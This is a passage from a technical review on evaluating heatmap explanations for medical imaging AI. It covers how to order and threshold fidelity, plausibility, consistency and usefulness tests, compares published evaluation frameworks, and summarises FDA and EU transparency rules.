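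Jin and colleagues recommend the reverse order in their guidelines for clinical explanations. They call truthfulness, their word for fidelity, the "gatekeeper" of plausibility. Without fidelity, doctors may reject a correct diagnosis because the explanation method produced a strange map, or accept a wrong one because the map looks sensible. A plausibility result is therefore hard to interpret until someone has tested fidelity.

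*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, which takes its examples from education, arranges the criteria in two branches. One leads from plausibility to intelligibility, and the other requires an explanation to be stable before it can be faithful. A useful explanation has to be above a minimum on both faithfulness and intelligibility, and neither comes first. This fits the evidence better than a single sequence does. But requiring stability before faithfulness is too strict, because the heatmap in the earlier example of a patient with a cloudy area in each lung was faithful but unstable.

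More recent advice for radiologists also starts with technical tests. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* summarises a 2026 journal article by Savage and colleagues, who recommend establishing technical robustness before matching the explanation to the task and adapting it to its users. They warn against persuasive explanations that fail sanity checks.

The best order therefore depends on who is doing the evaluation. A developer looking for shortcuts should test fidelity first and, if an implausible map passes, treat it as a useful discovery. A hospital choosing among finished products can reasonably start with plausibility, since it can't retrain the model and won't want a display that puzzles its doctors. A regulator needs the fidelity result for any heatmap a manufacturer presents as the model's reasoning, and should not accept a scorecard that stops at the first failure.

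All three would benefit from running the consistency, plausibility and fidelity tests on every candidate before deciding whether to pay for a reader study. This usually adds some computing time and perhaps some outlining, but it saves at least as much of the clinicians' time as the recommended sequence.

### Setting a pass mark

*Evaluating Explainability* requires an explanation to pass the first three criteria before a reader study, but sets no thresholds. Lago and colleagues leave developers to define and justify one for each application, task and type of image. They also want the scorecard to explain the meaning and weight of each criterion, since one device may need high consistency and another high fidelity.

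Pass marks suit safety decisions better than weights because they stop high scores on some criteria from making up for a low score on another. Suppose explanation A scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for plausibility and 0.20 for fidelity, while explanation B scores 0.65 on all three. With equal weights, A ranks higher, averaging 0.70 to B's 0.65. With a pass mark of 0.6 on each criterion, A fails and B passes.

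But thresholds also have problems. An explanation that scores 0.59 on one criterion and 0.95 on the others fails too, although it may be better than B. A good explanation is also more likely to fail by chance as the number of tests grows. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing them all.

Small test sets make a pass/fail verdict less certain. In a trial like the mammogram study, 75 images contain a lesion. If the hottest pixel falls inside the lesion in 60 of them, the hit rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 88%. Because that interval extends below 75%, the developer can't be sure that the explanation meets a pass mark of 75%. The scorecard should therefore give the score and its interval as well as the verdict.

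Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. *CAMEO*, for example, counts a skin heatmap as unstable when its similarity falls below 0.7, but nothing suggests that a heatmap scoring 0.69 would mislead a doctor while one scoring 0.71 would not. A threshold is easier to defend when it is based on a comparison, such as the effect of removing patches at random or the overlap between two radiologists' outlines.

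Jin and colleagues faced this problem when they judged 16 heatmap methods against each of their guidelines. In one of their fidelity tests, 0 meant no better than a random heatmap and 1 was the maximum. On brain tumours, the best methods scored about 0.5. The team had no benchmark for whether that was good enough, and thought the answer might depend on the task. On knee scans, every method scored about 0, which would fail under any reasonable threshold.

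The methods' ranking on brain tumours also did not correlate significantly with their ranking on knees (0.24, where 1 means identical rankings). A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a method that passed on one organ will pass on another.

A developer can also make a weak explanation pass by choosing a favourable metric when metrics for the same criterion disagree. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used their LATEC benchmark to score 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics across photographs, medical images and 3D data. They checked whether the metrics for one criterion gave a method more similar ranks than random numbers would. For Occlusion, Input×Gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT on images, the metrics did so in only about 27% of cases.

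In the other cases, a developer could try several fidelity metrics and set the pass mark on the one that gave the best result. The only protection against this is to fix the metric, its settings and the pass mark before testing, and to publish the results for any other metrics tried.

Benchmarks can't replace testing on the device itself. Klein and colleagues found that Expected Gradients was the best method overall, but in the head and neck cancer study it ranked second to last for fidelity, despite ranking first for consistency.

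### What other lists include

The four criteria are shorter than the two lists they simplify, Jin's guidelines and Quantus. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, sorted their metrics into six categories. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review by Nauta and colleagues, has twelve properties, all beginning with "co". These lists and LATEC correspond roughly to the four criteria as follows:

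| List | Consistency | Plausibility | Fidelity | Usefulness | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | None | Informative plausibility | Truthfulness | Understandability, clinical relevance | Computational efficiency |
| Hedström and colleagues | Robustness | Localisation | Faithfulness, randomisation | None | Complexity, axiomatic tests |
| Nauta and colleagues | Continuity | Coherence | Correctness, completeness | Context | Consistency, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, controllability |
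| Klein and colleagues | Robustness | None | Faithfulness | None | Complexity |

The names of the criteria are easy to misread. Nauta's "consistency" means that the same image gets the same explanation each time, while "continuity" means that similar images get similar explanations. The meaning of "coherence" varies even between papers that use Nauta's list. *Unifying VXAI* reports Nauta's meaning as agreement with what the user already knows, but *EXCODER* (2026), a study of models for time series, measures it as agreement between different explanation methods. A scorecard should therefore define each criterion in a sentence instead of relying on its name.

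Contrastivity is the most useful item that the four criteria leave out. It requires the explanation for one answer to differ from the explanation for another. Eigen CAM can't do this because it doesn't use the class score, so it would produce the same map for "benign" and "malignant". The mammogram trial couldn't reveal this problem because its detector detected only one kind of object. Developers of models with several classes could add a contrastivity test under fidelity.

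Axiomatic tests check whether an explanation satisfies a mathematical rule, such as the rule that the scores must add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Integrated Gradients satisfied this rule in the earlier linear-model example, where the scores 2, 0 and −3 added up to the output of −1. Passing such a test doesn't show that the baseline was a sensible choice, so it adds little to a scorecard for clinicians.

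Complexity, meaning how concise an explanation is, matters to clinicians because they have little time. *Evaluating Explainability* cites an experiment in which people took 140% longer to answer questions when they had a detailed diagram of the model's evidence, while ordinary heatmaps didn't slow them down. An interactive version of the diagram cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%, so length alone is a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to use.

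The usual complexity metrics are also unsuitable for heatmaps. Klein and colleagues found that they treat every pixel separately and favour maps that highlight very few pixels. A few scattered bright pixels can therefore score better than one smooth Grad-CAM blob, although most people would find the blob simpler. For now, reader studies are a better way to judge whether an explanation is too complicated.

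Computing time is easy to measure and can rule out a method entirely. On the brain tumour scans, Jin and colleagues recorded these average times per heatmap on 2022 hardware:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients | 67 seconds |
| LIME | 7.5 minutes |
| Occlusion | 29 minutes |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 37 minutes |

Occlusion had the largest gap in plausibility between right and wrong predictions in the same study, but it took 29 minutes to produce a map, which is too long for a doctor treating a stroke. Newer hardware shortens these times, though methods that rerun the model thousands of times will still be slower than those that run it once. The scorecard could list the computing time in its descriptive part, next to the software version.

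Hou and colleagues name both computing efficiency and generalisability as practical requirements for deploying an explainable system. A hospital whose scanners differ from the developer's would want to know whether the results for all four criteria hold on its own images.

### What regulators ask for

Official documents recommend transparency but don't require heatmaps or set scores they must reach. In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published joint guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available", which allows for devices that can't explain their outputs.

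The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This requirement is closest to the understandability part of usefulness. It doesn't include a deletion test or an overlap score, and a manufacturer could try to meet it with clear instructions and no heatmap.

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so a manufacturer can't avoid FDA review by adding an explanation.

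A heatmap would even conflict with the approved purpose of triage software, which moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue, because the FDA's definition of such software excludes marking a location on the image. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023), in *The clinician-AI interface*, examined 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the FDA had cleared between January 2016 and October 2023, and 59% were triage software. The main study that the FDA required for such software tested the AI's performance without clinicians.

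The products in that survey most commonly offered no explanation. Among those that did, marking a location was by far the most common form of explanation. Five products described findings in words, five gave measurements such as a lesion's size, one showed similar cases, and none used altered images. McNamara and colleagues counted anything on the screen that supported the prediction as an explanation, including a box drawn by a lesion detector, which may be a finding rather than an explanation.
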